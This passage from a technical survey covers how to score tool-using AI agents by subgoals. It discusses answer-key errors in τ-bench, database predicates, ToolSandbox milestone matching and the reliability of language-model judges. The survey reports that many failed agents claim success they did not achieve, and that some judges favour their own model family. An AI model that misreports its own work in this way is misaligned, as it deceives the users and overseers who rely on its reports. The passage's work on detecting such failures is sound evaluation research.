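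None of these experiments involved an agent talking to a customer. For such tasks, the model would also need to quote the company's policy. The policy document requires Mei to confirm the return, so a checklist based only on her brief would probably omit the confirmation.

### Errors in the answer keys

Converted subgoals are only as good as the key they come from. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, reviewed every τ-bench task by hand and published corrections to the reference actions of 24 airline tasks (out of 50) and 18 retail tasks (out of 115). The faults include the following:

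| Fault | Original key | Corrected key |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | Exchange an item for the identical item | Exchange it for the cheapest version |
| Forbidden action | Send a $150 certificate to a passenger | Send nothing, because the passenger isn't changing or cancelling the flight |
| Missing action | Do nothing | Cancel the reservation |
| Only one of several correct endings | Book with no checked bags | Book with either no bags or three free bags |

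Cuadron and colleagues also found that the briefs for 31 airline and 53 retail tasks lacked necessary details. For instance, a customer might ask to pay with "the credit card" when two are on file and only one of them matches the key.

Correcting the benchmark changed which model came first. On the original airline tasks, GPT-5 succeeded 45.3% of the time, behind Qwen3-Thinking at 49.3% and Claude Sonnet 4 at 51.3%. On the corrected tasks, GPT-5 led with 78.9%, followed by Claude with 72.1% and Qwen3 with 58.5%. The corrected version has clearer briefs as well as new keys, so the keys may not account for all of the gains.

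The number of corrections somewhat overstates the number of scoring errors. Seven of the 18 retail corrections only allow a different order of calls, swap one look-up for another or remove a calculation. These changes shouldn't normally affect the score when the benchmark compares end states.

Princeton HAL's leaderboard page, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, also lists 24 of the 50 airline tasks as having known issues and links to a curated subset of the other 26. This is probably not independent confirmation, since the page links to the SABER paper and gives the same number. The scores show that agents can pass some of the faulty tasks. An agent that failed all 24 could score at most 52%, but four of the 13 agents listed score higher, and the best reaches 58.8%.

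Vaghasiya and colleagues took a different approach and checked verdicts on actual attempts. They ran one agent on each of four benchmarks and collected 496 attempts. Three experts read the full record of each attempt, decided whether the agent had succeeded and settled their disagreements through discussion. The work took 89 hours, or about 11 minutes per attempt, which gives some idea of what human review costs even when nobody has to write any subgoals. The experts disagreed with the official verdict in 92 cases, or 18.5%:

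| Benchmark | How it scores an attempt | Attempts | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench retail | Database comparison and language assertions | 112 | 11 (9.8%) |
| MCP-Atlas | Language-model judge | 89 | 12 (13.5%) |
| BFCL v4 | Matching of tool calls and simulator state | 200 | 40 (20.0%) |
| LiveMCPBench | Language-model judge | 95 | 29 (30.5%) |

In eight of the 11 τ²-bench cases, the benchmark failed an attempt that the experts considered successful. In the other three, it passed an attempt that they considered a failure.

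These rates are specific to the agents tested, because a fault in a key matters only if an agent does something that triggers it. Vaghasiya and colleagues also propose their own benchmark in the same paper, so they had some incentive to find faults in the existing ones, but their published examples are detailed enough for readers to judge for themselves.

### What subgoals can reveal about a faulty key

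A subgoal derived from a faulty key has the same fault. If the key wrongly includes the $150 certificate, the corresponding note is "the agent sends a $150 certificate", and an agent can pass it only by breaking the policy.

The damage is smaller than under all-or-nothing scoring, however. If $f$ of a task's $m$ subgoals are wrong, an agent that does everything correctly has a progress of

$$1 - \frac{f}{m}$$

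where task success would be 0. In one airline task, the original key cancels reservation K1NW8N and books new flights with no checked bags. Cuadron and colleagues concluded that three, six or nine bags would be equally acceptable. An agent that books three bags fails the original database comparison. If the cancellation, flights, payment and bags are separate subgoals, it loses credit only for the bags. One of TED's notes is "Agent should cancel reservation K1NW8N", and that note is still right after the correction.

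Separate subgoals can also help people find what caused a failure. Vaghasiya and colleagues describe a τ²-bench task in which a customer cancels two flight reservations and asks what their other upcoming flights cost. (They list it under retail, although it concerns an airline.) The two remaining reservations cost $402 and $306, and the agent correctly answered $708. The answer key required the text "1628", a total that included reservations the customer was cancelling, so the agent failed the task.

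The single verdict made this look like an ordinary failure. The separate checks showed that the database was correct and that the agent had made all five expected tool calls, so the only problem was one figure in a message. An agent could do all the difficult work and then add up two prices wrongly, but the pattern is odd enough to justify reading the conversation.

Cuadron and colleagues had corrected a task involving one of the same reservations, but for a different reason. They thought the key upgraded the customer to the wrong cabin. Their published corrections cover the reference actions, so they could easily miss an error in a required figure. A single audit is therefore unlikely to find every fault.

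With many trials, an evaluator could look for subgoals that capable agents keep missing even when they meet all the others. Such a subgoal may be difficult rather than badly written. When Chong and colleagues ran GPT-4o mini 20 times on a task involving K1NW8N, half of the runs ended with a progress of 0.6 and 35% with 0.4. The main problem was the note about cancelling the reservation. In the run they examined, the agent was at fault because it hadn't checked the existing ticket, which was in basic economy, and so missed that it had to cancel the reservation before booking new flights.

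An unclear brief, by contrast, would probably make a subgoal's result vary across trials. For instance, if the brief doesn't say which credit card to use, the payment subgoal may pass in some trials and fail in others.

Splitting the key into subgoals doesn't help if the key lacks a requirement. In another τ²-bench task, a customer asks to return two orders, and the agent transfers the customer to a human without making either return. The key specifies an unchanged database, so the agent passes, although the experts judged the attempt a failure. Subgoals converted from this key would also omit the returns, so the agent would pass all of them. A checklist generated from the customer's request would probably include the returns, and comparing it with the key would reveal the conflict.

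Someone would still have to decide which of the two is right. Cuadron and colleagues removed a return from the answer key in two retail tasks where the conversation ends with a transfer to a human. They reasoned that the agent should not do anything irreversible once the customer has asked for a human.

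## Checking subgoals against database state and tool calls

A program can check many subgoals by reading the environment's records or the log of tool calls and comparing them with values from the answer key. It gives the same result whenever it reads the same records. The hard part is choosing what to compare and how strictly.

### Conditions on the final database

The simplest check is a predicate, a function that takes a database state and returns 1 if a condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. A good example comes from Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*. ThinkingBox runs agents in simulated business systems, and its benchmark has 507 tasks. In one of them, a traveller wants a quiet hotel room. At the start, the booking has no special requests and the support ticket is open. Three predicates describe what the agent has to change:

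| Record | Field | Required value |
|---|---|---|
| Booking BKG-44935348 | `special_requests` | Contains "Quiet room away from elevators and ice machines" |
| Ticket TCK-74016400 | `status` | "solved" |
| Ticket TCK-74016400 | `resolution_action` | "modification-completed" |

If $s$ is the final state, the first predicate is:

$$g_1(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s.\text{bookings}[\text{BKG-44935348}].\text{special\_requests} \text{ contains the text} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

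An agent that adds the request but leaves the ticket open passes one of three predicates. Every attempt starts from a fresh copy of the same records, so any change in the final state must come from that attempt.

Like τ²-bench's assertions, predicates check only the fields they name. An agent that added the request and also cancelled another customer's booking would pass all three predicates. ThinkingBox can also compare a hash of the whole database with the expected hash, which would catch the cancellation. An evaluator can use predicates to check the subgoals and compare all the other fields to find unwanted changes.

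Before using a predicate, it's worth checking that it is false in the starting database and true after the reference actions. Barres and colleagues do something similar for τ²-bench's telecom tasks. Their generator confirms that the assertions hold after all the solution steps have run, and that the task remains unsolved until then. Without such a test, an agent can get credit for conditions that were true from the start. AgentBoard's spreadsheet tasks have this weakness, because Ma and colleagues score the share of cells that match the finished spreadsheet, including cells that never needed to change.

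### Reading the state partway through a conversation

The final state doesn't show when a record changed, or whether the agent changed it and then changed it back. An evaluator can recover this information by replaying the start of the conversation.

In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) used this method on τ²-bench to test whether agents can report their own progress. They told each agent to end every message to the customer with one of four tags, meaning that the agent is still gathering information, that it is ready to act, that something has changed but work remains, or that the task is complete. To find the correct tag for a message, they replayed the conversation up to that point in a fresh environment and read the resulting state before looking at the agent's tag.

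In symbols, if $a_1, \dots, a_j$ are the tool calls made before message $k$ and $s_0$ is the starting state, the state at that message is

$$s_k = a_j(\cdots a_2(a_1(s_0)))$$

and the evaluator computes $g(s_k)$ for each subgoal $g$. In telecom tasks, the list has to include the customer's tool calls, since the customer operates the phone. Suppose a phone is in airplane mode and its mobile data is switched off. If a replay up to the sixth message ends with airplane mode off and mobile data still off, the agent had met one subgoal by then and not the other.

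Replay can't distinguish an agent that is still asking questions from one that is ready to act, because the database is the same in both cases. Wang and colleagues therefore accepted either of the first two tags before the first database change.

Wang and colleagues also found that checking database state alone was not enough for 20 tasks in which the agent has to transfer the customer to a human. The assertions for these tasks hold from the beginning, so an early version of the scoring rule marked the tasks complete at the first message. After an audit, they added the condition that the agent had called the transfer tool.

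The results suggest that agents would be unreliable if asked which parts of a task they had finished, although asking would be easier than checking the database and tool calls. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 tagged their current stage correctly in over 90% of messages before the first change and in about 88% after completion, but in only 5.8% and 11.5% of messages, respectively, in between. For the five models that did worst in this middle stage, most of the wrong tags named a stage the agent had already passed. After a program removed the extra formatting around its replies, GPT-6 Astra was right every time in the middle stage but only 48.1% of the time after completion.

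Replay works only if the same calls always produce the same state. That may not be true in ToolSandbox, where the weather and stock tools depend on live web services. ToolSandbox avoids this problem by saving a snapshot of every database at each point in the conversation. Saving snapshots is probably better for a new benchmark, while replay is useful for old trajectories that have only a log.

### Matching tool calls

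Some subgoals, such as look-ups, leave no mark on the database, so an evaluator has to find them in the log of tool calls.

A program matches a call by comparing the call's name and arguments with the reference. For Mei Davis's return, the order number and payment method should match exactly. The items should match as a set, because the agent can list them in any order. A separate check on the payment method shows exactly where the agent that chose a gift card went wrong.

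Differences in formatting shouldn't affect a tool call's score. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao et al., 2025) compares calls as abstract syntax trees, which represent their parsed structure. The evaluator can then compare each named argument separately, regardless of spacing or order. ToolSandbox uses a similar method.

Free text needs a looser comparison. For the content of messages, ToolSandbox uses ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order. If the longest shared sequence has $L$ words and the texts have $m$ and $n$ words, the usual form of the score is:

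$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2L}{m+n}$$

Suppose the expected message is "Running late, be there at six". Three possible messages would score as follows:

| Message sent | Shared words | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "Sorry, running late, be there at six" | 6 | 0.92 |
| "Running late, be there at seven" | 5 | 0.83 |
| "Delayed, will arrive around 6pm" | 0 | 0 |

The second message scores 0.83 despite giving the wrong time, while the third is correct and scores 0. A loose comparison allows small changes in wording, but it doesn't separate important words from unimportant ones. When one detail is essential, as the time is here, it's safer to check that detail separately.

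AgentBoard mostly checks subgoals with regular expressions, which are text patterns with variable parts. One pattern is "You pick up the pencil" followed by any number, so it matches whichever pencil the agent finds. Another, for a task about freezing orange juice, accepts a range of thermometer readings because the agent only has to take a measurement. AgentBoard matches these patterns against the environment's responses, so the agent can't meet a subgoal just by claiming to have picked up the pencil.

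For database queries, Ma and colleagues compare results instead of arguments. They run the reference calls and turn each output into a subgoal. This helps when two different queries return the same record, a problem for EgoBench's literal comparison of arguments. The method could still fail an agent whose broader query returned the right record along with several others. Ma and colleagues also designed the tools so that no combination of other calls could produce the same output, which keeps the subgoals necessary.

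The resulting scores agree well with human judgment. Four people who had helped design the benchmark rated agents' progress on 60 trajectories for each of eight tasks, without seeing the automatic scores. The correlation between their ratings and the automatic scores was above 0.95 on every task. Outside raters might agree with the scores somewhat less.

A matching call doesn't prove that the action happened. In ToolSandbox's cellular-service task, the agent can call `send_message` with correct arguments and get a connection error. For actions that change a record, the evaluator should therefore check the record, or at least the result of the call.

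### How ToolSandbox matches milestones to a trajectory

ToolSandbox combines all of these comparisons in one procedure, which has to find the point in a trajectory, if any, that corresponds to each milestone. Lu and colleagues count every message between the user, the agent and the tools as a turn, so a "snapshot" below means the state after one such message, including the databases and the record of tool calls.

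The procedure has five steps.

Each milestone specifies the rows that should be in a database and how to compare each column. For example, a phone number must match exactly, while the text of a message is compared using ROUGE-L. Each comparison gives a score from 0 to 1.

**2. Combine the columns into a score for each row.** If a row has $C$ columns to check and $q_c$ is the similarity for column $c$, the row's similarity is the geometric mean:

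$$d = \left(q_1 \times q_2 \times \cdots \times q_C\right)^{1/C}$$

If the agent sends "Sorry, running late, be there at six" to the right number, the row scores $\sqrt{1 \times 0.92} = 0.96$, but if it sends the same text to the wrong number, the score is $\sqrt{0 \times 0.92} = 0$. An ordinary average would give the second case 0.46.

**3. Pair the rows.** When a milestone expects several rows, the program tries to pair each one with a row in the snapshot. It chooses the pairing with the highest geometric mean, so two messages can appear in either order. The result is $\text{sim}(v_i, s^t)$, the similarity between milestone $v_i$ and snapshot $s^t$.

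**4. Assign milestones to snapshots.** The program looks for the assignment with the highest average similarity that respects every arrow in the directed acyclic graph of milestones. If $f(i)$ is the snapshot assigned to milestone $i$ and there are $m$ milestones, the score is:

$$s_{+} = \max_{f} \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \text{sim}\left(v_i, s^{f(i)}\right) \quad \text{with } f(i) < f(j) \text{ for every arrow } i \to j$$

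Each snapshot can hold only one milestone.

**5. Apply the minefields.** The program repeats the procedure for the minefields, and any similarity above 0 reduces the whole score to 0. Loose text comparison is therefore a poor choice for minefields. If a minefield forbids a certain message and compares its text with ROUGE-L, a harmless message to the same person could trigger it by sharing a single word.

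A milestone can also refer to an earlier one, which is useful when the correct value can't be known in advance. In a task about the user's current location, for example, the program can take the location returned by one tool and check that the agent passed it to the next tool. Another comparison tests whether a particular database changed between two milestones, so it can catch an unwanted edit in the middle of a task.

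### A worked example: the unsent text message

In the cellular-service task, the agent has to turn on the service (1) and search the contacts (2) in either order, then call `send_message` (3) so that the message appears in the database (4).

Suppose a successful attempt produces six snapshots:

1. The user asks the agent to send the message.
2. The agent searches the contacts and finds the number.
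3. The agent calls `send_message` and gets a connection error.
4. The agent turns on cellular service.
5. The agent calls `send_message` again, and it works.
6. The agent tells the user that it has sent the message.

To keep the numbers simple, we'll assume that the log includes failed calls and that milestone 3 checks only the phone number, leaving the text to milestone 4. The agent adds "Sorry" to the text, as above. The similarities are as follows, with the best assignment in bold:

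| Milestone | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Service is on | 0 | 0 | 0 | **1** | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Contact search | 0 | **1** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Call to `send_message` | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | **1** | 0 |
| 4. Message in database | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.96 | **0.96** |

Milestone 3 has two perfect matches. If the program chose the failed call in snapshot 3, milestone 1 would have to come earlier, when the service was still off. The best average would then be $(0 + 1 + 1 + 0.96)/4 = 0.74$. Choosing the second call allows all four milestones to match:

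$$s_{+} = \frac{1 + 1 + 1 + 0.96}{4} = 0.99$$

If the scenario also had a minefield against deleting contacts, and the agent had deleted one, the final score would be 0.

Now suppose the agent turns on the service but never tries again. In snapshot 5 it tells the user that it has sent the message, and in snapshot 6 the user thanks it and ends the conversation. The table becomes:

| Milestone | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
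|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Service is on | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Contact search | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Call to `send_message` | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Message in database | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Milestone 4 can't match anything. Milestones 1 and 3 each have a match, but in the wrong order, so only one of them can count. The best average is:

$$s_{+} = \frac{1 + 1 + 0 + 0}{4} = 0.5$$

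Two assignments give this score, one in which the agent turned on the service but never made a valid call, and another in which it made the call but never turned on the service. Anyone who reads the individual milestones to find the cause would get a different answer depending on how the program breaks the tie. Counting only successful calls would remove the ambiguity, because the failed call would no longer match milestone 3.

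Even with a clear assignment, someone may have to read the trajectory to understand a failure. Lu and colleagues describe an attempt in which GPT-4o met the earlier milestones, dealing with the phone's settings and requesting the current location, but missed the last one. It had spent so many turns on the settings that it reached the turn limit before it could finish.

### Actions that the agent confirmed but never made

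The agent in the second attempt told the user it had sent the message, and someone reading only the conversation would have no reason to doubt it. Microsoft describes the same problem in the quiet-room task, where the agent checked the reservation and said it had added the request, but the `special_requests` field was still empty, which the first predicate detects.

Agents often claim success when they have failed. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 1,730 failed attempts at τ²-bench tasks by eight model families. The agent's last message claimed success in 45% of the airline failures and 47% of the retail failures, but only 3% of the telecom failures, perhaps because the customer can check whether the phone works. Advani also studied AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate personal apps and can record whether they think they succeeded. In the 1,879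 failed attempts with such a record, the agent reported success 75.8% of the time.

These figures don't measure how often the agent did nothing. Advani identified the τ²-bench claims by searching the last message for phrases such as "successfully" or "has been". If the agent in Mei's task refunds a gift card and tells her that it has processed the return, the attempt would count as a false success even though the return exists. Faulty answer keys could also cause true claims to be counted as false successes.

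Microsoft's analysis of failures in ThinkingBox gives some idea of how often the action is missing altogether. It tested 12 models, ran each task 20 times and assigned every failed run to one main category:

| Main problem | Average share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| A tool error or failed look-up from which the agent didn't recover | 77.5% |
| The agent changed the wrong record or used a wrong value | 12.1% |
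| An incomplete, contradictory or premature reply | 7.9% |
| The agent looked things up but never attempted the change | 2.5% |

Agents failed far more often because they didn't recover from a problem with a tool than because they never attempted a change, which was rare. Checking only whether the agent made the right call could miss many of the failures involving tool problems, because that call may have returned an error.

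Reading the conversation is a poor substitute for checking the database records. Advani asked five language models to distinguish false successes from real ones in τ²-bench transcripts, using several prompts. The best AUC was 0.65, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and giving the models the full task specification didn't raise it.

### Meaning and equivalent wording

Code, by contrast, can confirm that a field contains a certain text, but not that a different text means the same thing. The quiet-room predicate requires an exact entry in the list of special requests. An agent that wrote "Quiet room, not near the elevator or ice machine" would fail both the predicate and the hash comparison, unless the tool or the instructions fixed the wording. Any free-text field makes the database check depend on wording, although Microsoft presents that check as the objective part of the test.

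Conversation is even harder to check. A program can verify that Mei sent a message between the agent's proposal and the tool call, but it can't reliably determine whether she agreed to the return. A search for "yes" would miss "go ahead" and would accept "yes, but what about the chair?" Lu and colleagues list mandatory confirmation among the problems that ToolSandbox leaves out.

These checks also can't measure tone, because no field records whether the agent was rude to a customer who had just said she was sad and in debt.

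In the quiet-room task, the agent also has to explain that the hotel can't guarantee the room. ThinkingBox checks the database with code, but since the explanation can be phrased in many ways, it asks a language model only whether the reply includes the warning.

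## Checking subgoals with a language-model judge

A language-model judge can handle varied wording better than code, but it can misread the record of a trial, so researchers compare its verdicts with those of human raters.

### How TED's judge reaches a verdict

TED, the grading-note framework by Chong and colleagues, leaves every check to a judge. In their experiments the judge was GPT-4.1, and it handled one note at a time:

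1. A program fills in a prompt with the user's task brief, one grading note, the trajectory of the agent's actions and reasoning, the agent's replies, and the full dialogue.
2. The judge decides which tools the subgoal requires and looks for them in the trajectory.
3. It writes a short argument, ignoring differences in style and grammar, and ends with a grade of C (complete) or I (incomplete).
4. The program repeats the check several times and takes the majority verdict.

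If $v_q$ is 1 when run $q$ ends in "complete" and 0 otherwise, the final verdict after $Q$ runs is:

$$v = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \sum_{q=1}^{Q} v_q > Q/2 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Under the prompt's rules, a subgoal is incomplete if the agent implies that it used a tool but the trajectory contains no such call. A thought about calling the tool doesn't count as a call. This rule should catch the agent that falsely claimed to have added the quiet-room request, as long as it never called the tool that updates the booking.

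The same rule could fail a good agent. Under the prompt, the judge must mark a subgoal incomplete if the trajectory has no tool call relevant to it, however good the agent's reply. But some subgoals don't need a tool. For example, an agent that has read the policy can tell Mei Davis that she may have only one of her two requests. A judge following the prompt literally would fail the agent if it did this without a tool call. The prompt also has no place for the policy document, so the judge can enforce a company rule only if a grading note spells it out.

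Taking the majority verdict from repeated runs reduces random mistakes. If a judge made such mistakes in 10% of its verdicts, a majority of three independent runs would be wrong only 2.8% of the time. However, runs of the same model on the same text aren't fully independent, because a judge that misreads a note in one run will probably misread it in the others. In the airline task about reservation K1NW8N, the judge's runs disagreed substantially in only two of 20 trials, but they could still have agreed on wrong verdicts.

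### Agreement with human raters

To find out how often the judge was right, Chong and colleagues had people label 274 subgoals from 79 sampled attempts. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of subgoals on which the judge and the human agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each kept their own totals of passes and failures but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

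Correcting for chance agreement matters because agents meet most of their subgoals. Suppose a human marks 36 of 40 subgoals as met. A judge that passes everything would agree with the human 90% of the time, but its kappa would be 0. A better judge that wrongly passes one subgoal and wrongly fails another would agree with the human 95% of the time. Chance agreement would be 82%, so its kappa would be $(0.95 - 0.82)/(1 - 0.82) = 0.72$.

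TED's judge achieved the following results:

| Agent | τ²-bench airline: kappa (subgoals) | ToolSandbox: kappa (subgoals) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.84 (42) | 0.92 (31) |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.71 (37) | 0.60 (40) |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 (27) | 0.80 (32) |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.93 (30) | 0.94 (35) |

By convention, values above 0.8 indicate almost perfect agreement and values between 0.6 and 0.8 indicate substantial agreement. The two lowest values are for GPT-4.1, the only agent that runs on the same model as the judge. The judge may be worse at detecting mistakes made by its own model, but the samples are too small to tell.

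With 27 to 42 subgoals per sample, one or two verdicts can change kappa considerably. If the judge in the example above wrongly failed one more subgoal, its kappa would drop from 0.72 to 0.63. The subgoals also come from only nine or ten attempts per sample, so a single confusing trajectory can lead the judge to make several mistakes.

The results probably look better than they are because Chong and colleagues counted every subgoal that raters labeled "ambiguous" as agreement with the judge. The kappa tables don't give the number of these cases, but even a few could matter. If two of the three failures on which the judge and human agreed in our example were really ambiguous, leaving them out would lower kappa from 0.72 to 0.47. Ambiguous cases are also where we most want to know whether the judge is reliable.

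Still, these results are much better than those of Advani's judges, which did only somewhat better than guessing on τ²-bench transcripts. Two differences may explain the gap. TED's judge checks one specific sentence, whereas Advani's judges had to decide whether the whole attempt had succeeded. TED also compared its judge's verdicts with human opinion, while Advani used the benchmark's scoring, which compares databases for retail and airline tasks.

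Human ratings are a weaker standard for the judge when an action fails silently. Chong and colleagues concede that their judge can't verify a database change that the trajectory doesn't show. For example, if the return tool reported success but never updated Mei's order, the trajectory would show a correct call and the judge would pass the subgoal. A human rater reading the same trajectory would make the same mistake, and the shared error would count as agreement in kappa.

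### Giving the judge the database changes

One remedy is to show the judge what changed in the database, as *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does. This extension of ToolSandbox has 511 tools and 258 scenarios in which users also send images. The judge, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, receives the completion criteria, the conversation, the tool calls with their results, the images and a list of database changes. Its prompt tells it to trust the tool results, database changes and images but not the agent's claims.

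This judge scores the whole attempt on five criteria instead of checking a list of subgoals. The criteria are whether the agent performed the main action, got every detail right, used tools validly, avoided side effects and gave accurate information. An attempt passes only if it meets all five.

The validation is more careful than TED's. Three experts independently labelled the same 100 trajectories, using the same information as the judge, including the database changes, but without seeing its verdicts. Pairs of experts agreed 89.3% of the time on average, with a mean kappa of 0.782. We can't expect a judge to agree with people much more than they agree with each other.

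The judge came fairly close, agreeing with the majority of the experts on 86% of trajectories:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Experts pass** | 32 | 12 |
| **Experts fail** | 2 | 54 |

Chance agreement is $0.44 \times 0.34 + 0.56 \times 0.66 = 0.519$, so kappa is $(0.86 - 0.519)/(1 - 0.519) = 0.709$. A pass from this judge is trustworthy, but it wrongly failed 12 of the 44 attempts that the experts passed. Anyone using it to find out why an agent failed would therefore spend some time examining attempts that had succeeded.

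Other models made different mistakes on the same trajectories. Qwen 3.5-397B had a slightly higher kappa, 0.741, but passed 18% of the attempts that the experts failed, compared with 4% for Claude. GPT-5.4 passed about as few of those attempts as Claude did, but it failed 41% of the attempts that the experts passed. The Qwen judge also seemed to favour its own family. It scored Qwen agents 6.8 points higher than a Gemini judge did, but other agents only 1.3 points higher. Claude showed no clear sign of this.

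A second judge in the same study, which checks whether the simulated user behaved properly, shows why raw agreement can mislead. It agreed with a human on 77% of trajectories, but its kappa was only 0.142. The human passed 90 of the 100 simulated users, and the judge flagged only four of the other ten.

Ma and colleagues didn't test the same judge without the database changes, so we don't know how much those changes helped. We also can't compare the kappa of 0.709 directly with TED's figures, because a verdict on a whole attempt combines many details, and a mistake about any one of them can reverse it.

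### Long trajectories

A judge may also struggle with the length of the record. *VitaBench* (Meituan LongCat team, 2025) tests agents on food delivery, restaurant and travel tasks that typically take 50 to 100 turns. People wrote a list of criteria for each task, such as "restaurant within 500m". The judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reads the conversation in windows of ten turns, each overlapping the previous one by two. With each window, it receives the full list of criteria and their current statuses, and updates any status that has changed.

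The list carries earlier results forward, so the judge doesn't have to rely on its reading of turn 5 when it gets to turn 60. However, the main text describes a met criterion as permanently marked, while the prompt lets the judge change it back if the agent overturns a correct result. If marks are permanent, an agent that books the right table and later cancels it still gets credit for the booking.

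The LongCat team compared four versions of the judge with human labels, using one agent's attempts at the hardest tasks:

| Version | Attempts passed | Agreement on tasks | Agreement on criteria | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window and criteria | 20% | 95% | 88.5% | 0.828 |
| Criteria, whole trajectory at once | 19% | 90% | 87.6% | 0.604 |
| Window, no criteria | 91% | 22% | – | 0.018 |
| Neither | 82% | 32% | – | 0.067 |

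Without a list of criteria, the judge passed almost everything. This is strong evidence for splitting a task into parts before asking a model to judge it, at least for a model of that generation. The window had a smaller effect, raising agreement by five points on whole tasks but by less than one point on individual criteria.

The gap between 95% and 88.5% matters for partial credit. When success requires meeting every criterion, a wrong verdict on one often doesn't change the result, because the agent has failed another. But a progress score uses every verdict, and here more than one in nine was wrong. A judge that is accurate enough to score task success may therefore be less suitable for diagnosing failures.

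In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) handled length in the opposite way, by giving the judge everything at once. Their agents operate a computer through screenshots and mouse clicks. The benchmark has 305 tasks with 2,814 subgoals, and each task's subgoals must be met in order. For every step, the judge identifies the subgoal the agent is working on and decides whether that subgoal is feasible, whether the step makes progress toward it and whether the step completes it.

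The final design came after two others:

- In the first, the judge looked at one step and one subgoal at a time. With the average of 55 steps and 9.2 subgoals, this takes about 500 calls just to find out which subgoal each step belongs to. The calls can run in parallel, but the judge doesn't know what the agent was doing a moment earlier.
- In the second, the judge saw one step, the full list of subgoals and its own earlier answers. A step could belong only to the same subgoal as the previous step or to the next one. This needed one call per step, but the calls had to run in sequence, which was slow.
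- In the final version, a single call contains every step and screenshot. Some requests reached 500 megabytes, and only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models accepted them.

The table below compares the best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, with a second human who labelled the same steps independently. The scores are macro-F1 out of 100, a measure that gives the rarer answer as much weight as the common one:

| Question about each step | Judge | Second human |
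|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is the agent working on? | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Is that subgoal feasible? | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Does the step make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Does the step complete the subgoal? | 94.3 | 97.6 |

Each question is scored only where the judge answered the previous one correctly, which may inflate the later scores. But the judge was also right about each subgoal's final status 94.1% of the time, close to the second human's 95.6%. Human annotators labelled 15.3% of steps as aimed at something infeasible, while the judge labelled only 5.1% that way. Judges therefore seem much better at recognizing a finished subgoal than an impossible one, which is a concern for tasks where the right response is to refuse or give up.

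The rule about order would need changing for customer-service tasks. Wang and colleagues removed tasks whose subgoals didn't depend on one another. In ToolSandbox's text-message scenario, the first two milestones can come in either order. A judge that could only move forward through the list would mislabel one of those orders.

### What separate verdicts cost

If a task has $m$ grading notes and the judge checks each one $Q$ times, a single trial needs

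$$N = m \times Q$$

calls. With five notes and three runs, that is 15 calls. The total grows quickly because benchmarks repeat their tasks. Chong and colleagues ran 21 airline tasks 20 times each, and their validation samples had roughly four notes per task. At three runs per note, scoring one agent with one type of simulated user would take about 5,000 calls.

Most of the cost comes from sending the same trajectory repeatedly. Many providers charge less when a prompt begins with text they have recently processed, but TED's prompt puts the grading note before the trajectory, so calls for different notes share little opening text. Moving the note to the end would make the trajectory eligible for this discount after the first call.

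The other designs need fewer calls. VitaBench's windows require eight calls for a 60-turn conversation, regardless of the number of criteria. OSWorld-Pro's single call costs about 82 cents per task with GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, costs about 5 cents and still gets 91.2% of the subgoals' final statuses right.

Customer-service trajectories contain text rather than screenshots, so a judge should usually be able to check all the notes in one call. However, the verdicts might influence one another. A judge that has just decided the agent did well on four notes might be more likely to pass the fifth. None of these four papers tests the same notes both separately and together, so it makes sense to compare the two methods on a sample before choosing the cheaper single call.

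Repeated runs of the judge may also be unnecessary for some purposes. Wang and colleagues used only one run after finding that their judge's average agreement with humans varied by no more than 0.6% across three. When Ma and colleagues ran their judge three times on fixed trajectories, agents' success rates varied by less than two points. But individual verdicts can change even when the averages don't. Someone who wants to know why one trial failed has more reason to repeat the check, since they can start by reading the verdicts that differ between runs.

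### Dividing the work between code and a judge

Code is the better choice for exact values in the records, and a judge is more useful where the subgoal depends on meaning. Most of the five kinds of subgoal have parts that suit each:

| Kind of subgoal | Use code for | Use a judge for |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on the database | Identifiers, amounts, dates and statuses | Whether a free-text field has the right meaning |
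| Required tool call | The tool's name, exact arguments and result | Free-text arguments |
| Order between events | The order of tool calls | Whether the user agreed before the call |
| Information given to the user | Whether a required figure appears | Whether the agent explained the figure correctly |
| Prohibition | Unwanted changes to records | False promises or forbidden advice |

Database scores alone would miss some of these problems. In MM-ToolSandBox, the judge failed about half of the attempts by GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.5 Opus that came close to the correct final state, often because of a wrong detail or an unintended action. Some of these failures were probably the judge's mistakes, given how many good attempts it rejected. Others came from wrong values that exact checks on each field would also have caught.

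Code and a judge can also check a single subgoal together. To check that Mei confirmed her return, a program could find the successful call to the return tool and pass only the messages before it to a judge. The judge would then decide only whether Mei agreed to return the bottle for a refund to her credit card. It would not see the end of the conversation, so a confident closing message couldn't affect its answer. Code could check the rest of the return. If the judge also checked that the agent had matched each saving to the right option, Mei's task would have two judged subgoals, which would take six calls if each were judged three times.

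## Turning subgoal verdicts into a score

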